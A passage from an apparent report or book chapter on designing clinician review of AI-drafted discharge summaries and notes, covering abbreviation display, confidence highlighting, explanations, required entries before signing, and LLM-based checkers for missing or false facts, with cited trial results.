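When a discharge summary leaves out parts of the patient's record, the display could mark only the few kinds of omitted passage that nearly always matter, such as a radiologist's recommendation, a result still pending at discharge or a discontinued drug. Marking every omitted sentence would be useless, because most of the record does not belong in the summary.

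### Keeping the original abbreviation

When software expands "PE" to "pulmonary embolism" and discards the original, the reader can't see that the abbreviation had other possible meanings. Showing both on the screen keeps that information visible and has almost no downside. In the paediatric discharge trial, clinicians corrected only about a quarter of the wrong expansions. No one has tested whether they would have corrected more with the abbreviation in view.

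Showing the original abbreviation beside its expansion might not be enough. If the output says "PE (pulmonary embolism)", a doctor who knows the patient had a pleural effusion may read "PE", think of the right meaning and skip the words in brackets. Displaying the alternatives together, as in "PE: pulmonary embolism or pleural effusion?", makes the choice harder to overlook. The doctor's answer should then replace the abbreviation in the final document.

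This treatment suits only abbreviations with more than one plausible meaning in the department. If the software also expands "BP" to "blood pressure" in every draft, readers will learn to ignore the brackets.

### Confidence displays and highlighting

Some systems show how confident the model is, either by giving a score for a piece of advice or by highlighting doubtful words in colour. This is meant to direct clinicians' limited attention to where the model is most likely to be wrong.

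*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. They checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the AI classed the pills as matching in colour, shape and markings. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions, which had a sharp peak when the model was confident and a flat spread when it was not. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, and the advice was wrong for 18 of the 100 bottles.

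| Bottle and AI advice (number of bottles in the AI rounds) | Correct without AI | Correct with AI, no confidence shown | Correct with AI and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advised rejecting (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advised accepting (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advised accepting (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advised rejecting (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

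Lester and colleagues concluded that the confidence display protected pharmacists against advice to accept a wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so 83.3% and 76.7% are 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. Even if every decision were independent, the data would be compatible with anything from a 14-percentage-point loss in accuracy to a 27-point gain.

The evidence is better that the display made pharmacists more inclined to reject bottles in general. Across all rows, those who saw it caught about 95% of the wrong drugs, compared with 91% for those who saw only the AI's verdict, but they also rejected 7.6% of the right drugs, compared with 4.6%. In signal-detection terms, this looks more like a lower criterion than greater sensitivity. That may be worthwhile, since a wrong drug can kill someone and a second look takes seconds. In a real pharmacy, however, nearly all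 bottles contain the right drug and the AI is usually correct. When both were true, the display raised the rejection rate from 0.8% to 5.9%, or about 50 extra rejections for every 1,000 correctly filled bottles.

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that pharmacists who saw the histogram looked slightly longer at the photograph of the pills, with a median of 0.92 seconds against 0.80. But in half of the trials, they looked at the histogram last before deciding. The display may therefore have directed them back to the photograph and also been the last influence on their decisions. They were faster than the other AI group in all four situations, so they were probably not checking much more thoroughly.

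Colouring uncertain words can make readers more likely to accept wrong responses. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight medical questions with the help of machine-written responses, half of which were wrong. One group saw darker red behind words with lower model confidence. This group agreed with the responses 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no confidence information. They agreed more often with wrong responses (57% against 52%) as well as right ones (89% against 83%), and their answers were no more accurate overall.

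One possible reason is that colouring some words makes the others look safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty in parts of a text, warns that a reader may reasonably assume unhighlighted text has been verified. It explains that this is dangerous because some methods measure uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers disagree. If the model repeats the same false claim every time, the claim gets a low uncertainty score and is left unmarked.

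In the invented summary, the model copied apixaban from a genuine list, so the drug probably would not be flagged as uncertain. The summary omits the nodule, so there is no text to colour. Only the expansion of "PE" might get a warning. The doctor could then correct it and sign with more confidence than before, even though the other two errors remain.

Nobody appears to have tested whether clinicians miss more errors in the unhighlighted parts of a draft. The experiment with laypeople did not measure this directly, and it used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A model with more accurate uncertainty estimates might have produced a more useful display.

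Highlighting can also mark evidence instead of doubt. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlighted the facts in its answer and the parts of the question they came from. Sixty-three students checked these answers faster than answers without highlights. The same paper cites work by Ramírez and colleagues (2019), in which good highlights saved time and effort but poor ones made people less accurate.

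In clinical drafts, it may be safest to highlight details that could harm the patient if they were wrong, such as every drug, dose and allergy, regardless of the model's confidence. Doctors would then know what the colour meant and would have no reason to think that anyone had checked the unhighlighted text.

### Explanations

Many decision-support systems show an explanation with their advice. For a prediction from an image, this is often a coloured patch over the region that most influenced the model. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that such explanations usually come from a second model that only approximates the first, so they may not reflect how the first one works. In one study she describes, the same explanation method highlighted partly different brain areas for each of three networks that classified brain scans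 for Alzheimer's disease.

A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023 tested whether image-based explanations protect clinicians from biased advice. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Consilium* that the biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that the explanations did not remove the harm. The study is now mainly of historical interest as a test of software, but the problem it exposed remains. A coloured patch on an image helps only clinicians who can tell that the model has relied on the wrong part of the image, and clinicians with that skill may not need the patch.

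Written explanations are more persuasive. Bokov and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Another study they cite, by Turpin and colleagues (2023), found that a model's stated reasoning can justify an answer while omitting a factor that the answer depended on. A doctor may read an explanation as evidence for the advice, when it is only more output from the same system.

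Explanations can also replace checking. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, one group saw the model's answer as a diagram of arguments for and against, each with its own uncertainty score. They opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for the group with no uncertainty information, and searched the web less often. A designer who added such a diagram to encourage checking would therefore have reduced it. However, the diagram group did not agree with the model more often, and their accuracy was about the same, so the experiment does not show that checking less did any harm.

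Explanations may help when clinicians ignore good advice. Hildt describes software in Copenhagen that monitored emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests. It detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more than those who worked without them. The alerts came without reasons, which may be why dispatchers disregarded them, although no study has confirmed this. But if explanations make people more willing to accept advice, they also make people more likely to follow wrong advice, which is probably the greater danger when a tired doctor reads advice that seems plausible.

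A safer explanation would list the facts in the patient's record that support the advice and those that count against it, with the source text for each. For "pulmonary embolism", the first list would contain the ward's "PE" and the second the scan report, which mentions fluid but no clot. The doctor could check both in seconds. However, a model that overlooked the scan report when it wrote the draft may overlook it again when it lists the evidence.

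### A system built for verification

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these choices in one system, which drafts reports for patients with long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Each topic has the same three parts: what happened, why it matters and what to do next. Charts of the patient's readings appear beside the sentences they support, and when data are missing, the system marks the gap in the draft instead of filling it with a guess. If a patient has missed an essential task, such as daily blood-pressure checks, the system marks the case as urgent regardless of the other readings.

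Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and rated them on a scale where 5 meant as good as their usual manual work. The reports averaged 4.86 for quality and 5.08 for ease of finding information, and the physicians changed only about 8% of the text. But time saved scored 4.79, so they did not think the system had saved them any time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' professional responsibility for any mistake, which led them to check everything, however good the draft was.

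The study was small, and its finding about time comes from ratings rather than measured times. The researchers did not plant errors, so the absence of safety-critical problems in 24 reports is little evidence of whether the physicians would have caught one. The true rate of such problems could still be as high as about 12%.

A hospital also cannot assume that responsibility will always make clinicians check everything. The physicians who answered patient messages missed two thirds of the errors, and the Norwegian physicians opened fewer than one link on average for their third patient. Three physicians in an evaluation probably checked more carefully than they would have at the end of a shift.

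Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems should let physicians verify selectively, for instance by checking most closely where the model is least confident. That would leave errors made with high confidence unchecked. Choosing what to check by potential harm avoids this problem, because the doctor would compare every medicine with its source and skim the account of the patient's week, however confident the model was.

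A hospital that adopts such a layout to catch more errors should not also expect it to shorten reviews. If managers give each doctor more drafts to sign because the screen is clearer, doctors will probably stop comparing the drafts with the record before they skip anything else.

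## Requiring an action before the output is accepted

A doctor can sign a clearly laid-out draft without taking it in, so some systems require her to act before she signs. The simplest requirement is ticking a box labelled "I have reviewed this note". She can tick it whether or not she has read the draft, and after a few weeks she may tick it without thinking. A stricter system requires her to answer a question she could not answer by skimming, such as whether the patient is going home on a blood thinner.

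A forcing function is a design feature that blocks the next step until the user has done something specific. Many cash machines, for example, return the card before they hand over the money, so customers rarely leave the card behind. A compulsory tick box also blocks the next step, but a clinician can tick it without checking the output. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm AI recommendations before these enter the medical record. A hospital could follow that advice with either a tick box or a question about the patient, and trials of ordering software suggest that the choice matters.

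### Identifying the patient before ordering

A doctor who moves between charts all day can easily order a drug or test in the wrong chart. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, found these mistakes by searching computer logs for cases where a clinician places an order, promptly cancels it and then places it for a different patient. They confirmed 170 of 223 such events (76%) as real errors. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a page about the team's research, gives a rate of 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, so this is the kind of rare error people tend to miss.

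The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual, and the other two had to verify the patient's identity first.

| What the clinician had to do before ordering | Odds of a wrong-patient event, compared with no check (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Click once to confirm the name, sex and age on the screen | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
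| Type the patient's initials, sex and age | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) |

The click prevented about one in six events, and typing about four in ten. About a quarter of the events were false alarms. If typing had no effect on those, it prevented about half of the real errors.

However, the logs show only the errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method captures near misses that never reached the patient. If typing mainly prevented slips that doctors would have spotted within minutes anyway, it prevented less harm than the trial suggests.

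The trial also does not show whether the typing mattered or only the pause. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a pause without typing in five New York emergency departments (*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*). Clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 according to NEJM Journal Watch, and were still 24.8% below the original rate two years later. This was a before-and-after study, so the 30% is not directly comparable with the randomised trial's results, but it suggests that a pause can substantially reduce wrong-patient orders without any typing.

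*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes an emergency department where staff had to type the patient's initials and birth year. Near misses fell by 35% over eight weeks. Some staff said they noticed they had the wrong patient before they typed anything, which again suggests that the pause, or knowing they would have to answer, helped them catch the error.

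Each check takes little time, but the checks appear very often. In Green's study, clinicians spent an average of 4.2 seconds on the confirmation screen, which added about two minutes to a shift. Because they saw the screen many times for each error it prevented, preventing one error took 1.5 hours of physician time. In the smaller emergency department, typing the initials and birth year added 6.2 seconds to each session at first, and about 4.0 seconds for staff who knew the system better.

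Restrictions that do not make anyone check the patient's identity seem to work less well. Safety guidance in the United States used to recommend that doctors have only one patient's record open at a time. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019) tested this with 3,356 clinicians in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*. Clinicians limited to one record made wrong-patient errors in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions, compared with 88.0 for those who could open four. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* that the limit also encouraged risky workarounds, such as using a colleague's login or giving orders by word of mouth. The revised guidance no longer recommends the limit.

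Weatherford and colleagues also describe staff getting around barcode checks. A nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband at the bedside, but some staff scan a copy elsewhere, which passes the check without confirming who is in the bed. A forcing function can guarantee that someone supplies the input, but not that they obtained it as the designer intended.

Sometimes a better display makes the extra step unnecessary. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of more than 2.5 million orders, found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of a wrong-patient event with a photograph at a children's hospital system. Neither study randomised patients,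 so those with photographs may have differed in other ways. But because a photograph adds no step to the doctor's work, a hospital should try something like it before requiring everyone to type something.

### Correcting unsafe abbreviations

A required action can also change how doctors write when they are not using the software. Myers, Gojraty and colleagues (2011) tested this in *A randomized-controlled trial of computerized alerts to reduce unapproved medication abbreviation use*. They randomised 59 interns (doctors in their first year after medical school) to three versions of a program for writing daily notes. When an intern used a banned drug abbreviation, one version did nothing, another corrected it automatically, and the third made the intern correct it. The researchers then counted the banned abbreviations in the interns' handwritten notes.

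All three groups used fewer of these abbreviations over time. The interns who had to make their own corrections improved significantly more than either other group. Myers and colleagues found no significant difference between automatic correction and no alerts.

Myers suggested in a Penn Medicine news release that people remember the rule better when they correct an abbreviation themselves. But the interns' knowledge of which abbreviations were banned did not improve during the trial, so they may only have changed a habit to avoid being interrupted.

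Automatic correction can still improve the document on the screen. In *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters*, a 2025 before-and-after study, an Australian hospital emailed its doctors and introduced software to expand 11 abbreviations. Use of those abbreviations in discharge letters fell by 43.6%. This does not contradict the trial with interns, because Myers and colleagues measured what doctors wrote by hand, without the software.

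The interns were correcting their own abbreviations, so they knew what they meant. A doctor who is asked to expand "PE" in a colleague's note may have to guess. Asking the ward doctor when she first types "PE" would therefore be better, because she still has the scan result in mind. The language model would then receive "pleural effusion" and would not have to interpret the abbreviation.

### Making a judgement before seeing the advice

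Before giving advice, a system can ask the clinician to record her own opinion. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment often did.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested such a requirement with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside each X-ray. The other eight had to record their own findings before seeing the assessment, and could then revise them.

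| | AI shown from the start | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

*Only for findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree.

Radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The four-point gain in accuracy when the AI was wrong is too small to distinguish from chance with so few participants. The extra step did not appear to add time, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate delay.

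Recording a judgement first also seems to have made radiologists reluctant to change it. They revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. The AI was more accurate (94%) than their final answers (90%). Those final answers matched the AI's 89% of the time, which implies that the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements. Some of the radiologists' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable readings, because the reference answers came from a majority vote of radiologists who often disagreed. But a hospital that asks for a judgement first should expect its clinicians to reject some good advice as well as bad.

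The radiologists who judged first also found the AI less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This side effect is worrying because a disagreement is often a good reason to ask someone else.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer made little difference for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 65% of the time if they had judged first and 67% if they had seen the AI's answer from the start. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have thought harder about the dangerous findings anyway. If so, judging first would add least for the findings where a hospital most wants protection. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

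### Delaying advice or showing it only on request

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Depending on the design, participants had to make an initial decision before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The 199 participants were online workers, not clinicians. From pictures of meals, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four.

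| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but participants still followed almost half of the wrong advice. On questions where the AI was wrong, they were much less accurate than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the 30-second wait to the less burdensome options.

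With forcing, people did much better when the AI was wrong but were no more accurate overall, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so the averages imply that they chose the correct ingredient about 67% of the time when the advice was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the loss of accuracy when it was right would have outweighed the gain when it was wrong.

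That calculation gives all errors equal weight, which a hospital should not do. If following bad advice could kill a patient and rejecting good advice would only delay a routine test, requiring an action could still be worthwhile. For a sepsis alert, where hours matter, rejecting good advice could be the more dangerous mistake.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex and rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, though these differences were not significant. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick the less safe one.

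Other experiments with laypeople have given mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen, in which people were slightly more accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and an earlier one of their own that found no effect. During a 30-second wait, a doctor with a full inbox is also likely to open another message, a habit that participants in a short online study may not develop. She may then return to the advice without having thought about the patient.

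### Editing a draft directly or by instruction

Unlike advice, a draft requires the clinician to produce a finished text, and how she edits it could affect how carefully she checks it. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital who answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some drafts directly, and revised others by telling the language model what to change. The ophthalmologists' colleagues then rated all the answers without knowing which method produced them.

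| | Writing from scratch | Editing directly | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Drafts that the doctor changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Answers rated harmful, out of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The doctors rated instructing the model as the least mentally and physically demanding method, although it took longer than editing directly. In five cases the model did not do what the doctor had asked, for instance deleting the second sentence instead of the third. The system highlighted each change, which helped the doctors notice and correct these mistakes. Raters judged the answers from this method slightly less harmful than those from direct editing, so the five errors do not show that it was less safe. Direct editing also left nine answers with clumsy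 phrasing or errors in grammar or punctuation.

Neither editing method forced the doctors to check anything, because they could submit a draft unchanged. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in advice that they could do so after one because it was "not completely wrong". When editing directly, doctors spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, judging by the averages. That is long enough to read about 60 words, but it leaves little time to think about what advice they would have given.

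Writing from scratch made the doctors form their own answers, but those answers were less accurate and complete than the edited drafts, and more often harmful. Making clinicians rewrite everything would therefore be a poor safety measure. The drafts contained no planted errors, so the study cannot show which method is best at catching them. The questions were also general, whereas a doctor checking a discharge summary can compare it with the patient's record.

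Sharma and colleagues suggest that hospitals could guard against automation bias by requiring doctors to justify their edits. This could backfire, because doctors would have to explain correcting an error but not accepting the draft. Gitau recommends making disagreement easy, which is safer. If a system has to require a reason, it should do so when a doctor keeps a statement that conflicts with the record.

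### Where to require an entry

A required entry would suit the wrong apixaban instruction in the invented discharge summary, because the error is dangerous and plausible and the doctor can find out the right answer. Before showing her the draft, the software could require her to answer the question "What should happen to this patient's blood thinner after discharge?" The options would be "continue", "stop", "change" and "not sure", with none preselected.

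The software has to hide every mention of apixaban until the clinician answers, including any in the account of the hospital stay. Otherwise she could copy "continue" from the draft without checking it, and her entry would be no better than a ticked box. For the same reason, the question should not be "The patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Is this correct?"

If the doctor remembers the bleed, she chooses "stop", and the software shows that her answer differs from the draft. If she doesn't, "not sure" should open the chart of doses given, where she can see that the apixaban ended on day four. Without a "not sure" option, a doctor who doesn't know will guess, and her guess will look like a considered answer.

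She could also choose "continue" because she remembers the patient's atrial fibrillation but not the bleed. Her answer would then match the draft, and the software would find no conflict. So the system still needs to compare the draft with the discharge prescription. When the two differ, it should show her both, because the veterinary radiologists rarely changed their minds after seeing only that the AI disagreed with them.

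The question should appear whenever the patient's record contains a blood thinner, whether or not the draft mentions one. If the question appeared only when the draft mentioned a blood thinner, it would not appear when the draft had left the drug out.

A hospital can estimate whether the entry is worth the time. Suppose 4,000 of its patients a year have a blood thinner in their record and each entry takes 15 seconds, so doctors spend about 17 hours a year on entries. If 1% of the drafts for these patients gave the wrong instruction and doctors caught a third of those errors by reading, about 27 would remain. If the entry stopped half of these, doctors would spend about an hour and a quarter on entries for each error prevented, slightly less than Green and colleagues found for wrong-patient orders.

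Ten such questions would add two and a half minutes to each draft, and doctors would soon learn to answer them as quickly as possible. A sensible limit is probably one or two per document, asked only when they apply to the patient. The missing lung scan would be a poor choice for a required entry, since the doctor may have forgotten it.

Doctors may start choosing "continue" before they have finished reading, even when the question is a good one, much as they dismiss familiar alerts. The lasting reduction in Green's study shows that this is not inevitable. Faster answers do not prove that it is happening, since staff in the smaller emergency department also became quicker as they learned the system. A better sign is that "continue" becomes more common while the number of patients whose blood thinner was stopped in hospital stays the same. The hospital could then change when the question appears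 or limit it to patients whose treatment changed during their stay. If the answers still do not match the record, the hospital should remove the question, because it takes up doctors' time and anyone who audits the summary will treat their answers as evidence of a check.

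## Running automated checks before the clinician reads

Software can compare every statement in a draft with the record before the doctor reads it, whereas a hospital can ask the doctor only one or two questions about each draft. The software can apply fixed rules, use a second language model to read the source and the draft, or list the facts in the source and look for each one in the draft. These checks catch different errors, and all of them raise false alarms that take up someone's time.

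### Rules that compare the draft with the record

In the invented discharge summary, a rule could catch the apixaban error in four steps:

1. The software finds each drug in the draft, with its dose and instruction ("apixaban, 5 mg twice daily, continue").
2. It converts the name to a standard code, so that a brand name and a generic name count as the same drug.
3. It looks up the code in the discharge prescription.
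4. It flags the draft if the draft continues a drug that the prescription does not contain.

Similar rules can compare the drugs in a draft with the patient's allergy list, a dose with the usual range, or "left knee" with the side on the operation booking. These comparisons give the same result at any hour of the shift, but the rules must first identify which drugs the draft recommends. That step is the hardest, because a draft can mention a drug without recommending it.

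Rules work only on facts coded in the record. The advice to repeat the lung scan was a sentence at the end of a report, so a rule would probably miss it. A rule can also fire in the wrong circumstances. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital, which also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. Allergy rules can also fire wrongly, because a patient's allergy list may include a drug the patient has since taken safely.

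### A second model that reads the source and the draft

A second language model, which researchers call an "LLM judge", can check text that no rule covers. It receives the source and the draft, with an instruction to report anything unsupported or missing, and returns a verdict or a score.

Fox and colleagues tested how well these checkers work in a companion paper to their census of AI scribes. They built 500 pairs of visit notes, each containing a complete note and a copy with a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in 202. The researchers took the correct facts from the transcripts rather than from clinicians' own notes, because all 98 of the clinician-written notes they audited differed from the transcript in some way that mattered.

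They then tried eight versions of the checker on 495 of the pairs. The versions differed in whether they looked for missing facts as well as unsupported statements, gave a yes/no verdict or a score, and ran once or eight times. The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the checker rated the faulty note below the sound one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

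For added or altered statements, the eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94. For missing facts, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

In daily use, the checker has no complete copy of the note to compare against, so its task is harder. The version with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other versions flagged over 40% of the notes with a missing fact, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

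A second model is more useful for catching false statements. On a separate set of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians, the best version detected 51% of the faulty texts at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

According to Fox and colleagues, the gap arises because a model can compare a false statement with the source, but a missing fact leaves no text in the note to check. The physicians who reviewed patient messages caught both kinds of error at similar rates, so the gap may be specific to language models.

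### Remedies that did not work

Fox and colleagues tried five ways to make the checkers better at finding missing facts. They broadened the instruction, changed the form of the answer, combined eight answers, reworded the prompt, and used software to search for a better one. Most of these changes made the checker more or less likely to flag any note, so detection and false alarms rose or fell together. Combining eight answers raised paired discrimination by only about 0.04 on average.

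One change of wording helped a little. The checker that the researchers' company uses in production was told that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not improve detection, but replacing it with an instruction to report missing facts raised detection to 25.6%, from 13.1% with the line deleted, without adding false alarms. However, the checker was already flagging 12.1% of complete notes, which is too many for a detection rate that low.

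The automated search seemed to find a better prompt, but the gain disappeared on 47 consultations that the search had not used. Giving the model more computation for reasoning raised one version's paired score from 0.57 to 0.67, but changing the task itself helped more.

### Listing the facts first

"Is anything missing?" is a hard question for a language model, but "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" is much easier. Fox and colleagues built a checker that turns the first question into a series of questions like the second:

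1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. Another step removes facts that are duplicated or unsupported, and grades the rest by how much harm their absence could do.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is present, partly present or absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

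The researchers also found that a single prompt could do much the same job if the model had enough computation to follow it. The prompt came from one of the automated searches. It has the model list the facts and then check for each one.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
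| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the flag contains | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation from the transcript | A score |

How the software combines its findings also affects how many missing facts it detects. On average, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with a missing fact contained 92.9%, because one absence among 38 facts barely changes the total. In a smaller test set, flagging notes with a low total detected 7.6% of the missing facts, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

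Both methods nearly always failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps caught none of 57 such cases and the single prompt caught four. These cases can still be dangerous, because the next doctor may read only the section that lacks the fact. The single prompt detected false statements well, but the separate steps were poor at this, so a hospital that uses the separate steps needs another check for false statements.

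Fox and colleagues, whose company sells evaluation tools, have a commercial interest in these results, and they designed the separate-steps method themselves. A physician sided with that method on all ten notes where it disagreed with an ordinary checker, but was also a co-author. In the study's favour, the researchers published their prompts and most of the checkers' judgements, and reported that their company's own production checker did badly.

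### What happened on real notes

Each test note had exactly one error. Fox and colleagues also ran the checkers on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in their census. Of these, 87 had a verified missing fact and 174 had no verified error.

The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 44.2% of the others. The separate steps flagged 51.7% and 22.4%, respectively. Real notes leave out more facts than the test notes did (the separate steps marked an average of 2.0 facts per note as absent, against 1.1 in the test notes), so both methods flagged a larger share of them. The census used a strict standard and could have missed genuine omissions, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct, and the false-alarm rates are upper limits.

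With a stricter threshold, the single prompt's detection rate fell to 32.2% and its false-alarm rate to 5.2%. The researchers chose that threshold using the same notes they tested it on, so it may do worse on new ones. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A hospital therefore can't rely on a vendor's threshold and has to set one using its own drafts.

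When the separate steps flagged a note with a verified missing fact, they correctly identified that fact about three-quarters of the time. This figure is approximate because it comes from automated word matching.

### Checking replies to patients

A reply to a patient can agree with the record and still be wrong for the clinic that sends it. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, tried to address this at Stanford by giving the checking model examples of local practice. For each draft, the software retrieved up to five similar past messages and the replies clinicians had sent. A physician then labelled the errors in 100 drafts, using a list of 59 error types.

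| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's error labels that the checker also gave | 29.4% | 57.8% |
| Checker's labels that matched the physician's | 22.7% | 44.0% |

The examples improved both figures. Simply making a checker flag more often would not do that. But the physician found errors in 57 drafts and the improved checker flagged only 36, so at least 21 faulty drafts got no flag. The checker would probably miss a larger share of faulty drafts in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many flagged drafts in the sample. Its most notable misses involved the clinic's own procedures, some of which nobody had written down.

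Chen and colleagues also used the checker to compare the drafts clinicians used with those they discarded. It found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. Clinicians tended to discard drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer. Four subtler errors were relatively more common in the drafts they used: failing to refer the patient for more urgent care, following the wrong guideline, leaving out advice on when to seek help, and overlooking another possible diagnosis.

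This fits the idea that clinicians filter out the errors they can see, but the evidence is weak. The largest of the four differences was 1.1 percentage points, and the 132 used drafts contained only 36 errors, so one or two errors could account for that difference. The error counts also came from the checker, which is unreliable.

### How many flags are right

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are missing a fact. At the rates from the test notes, the single prompt would flag 37 of those 100 and 56 of the 900 complete drafts, so about 40% of its flags would be right. At the rates from real notes, it would flag 85 of the incomplete drafts and 398 of the complete ones, so about 18% of its flags would be right.

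| Checker and source of its rates | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary checker, test notes | 8 | 59 | 12% |
| Separate steps, test notes | 25 | 24 | About 50% |
| Single prompt, test notes | 37 | 56 | 40% |
| Separate steps, real notes | 52 | 202 | 20% |
| Single prompt, real notes | 85 | 398 | 18% |
| Single prompt, real notes, stricter threshold | 32 | 47 | 41% |

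The ordinary checker is hardly better than picking drafts at random, since 10% of all the drafts are missing a fact.

The choice between the other checkers is less obvious. If a doctor spends a minute on each flag, 483 flags take about eight hours and 93 flags take about an hour and a half. The extra six and a half hours find another 48 missing facts, or one every eight minutes. Many hospitals would spend that time to find a lung nodule. But the calculation assumes that the doctor reads the 483rd flag as carefully as the first, even though about four in five of the earlier flags were wrong.

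If only 20 of the 1,000 drafts were missing a fact, the single prompt would raise about 7 true flags and 61 false ones, assuming the same rates as on the test notes.

### Alert fatigue

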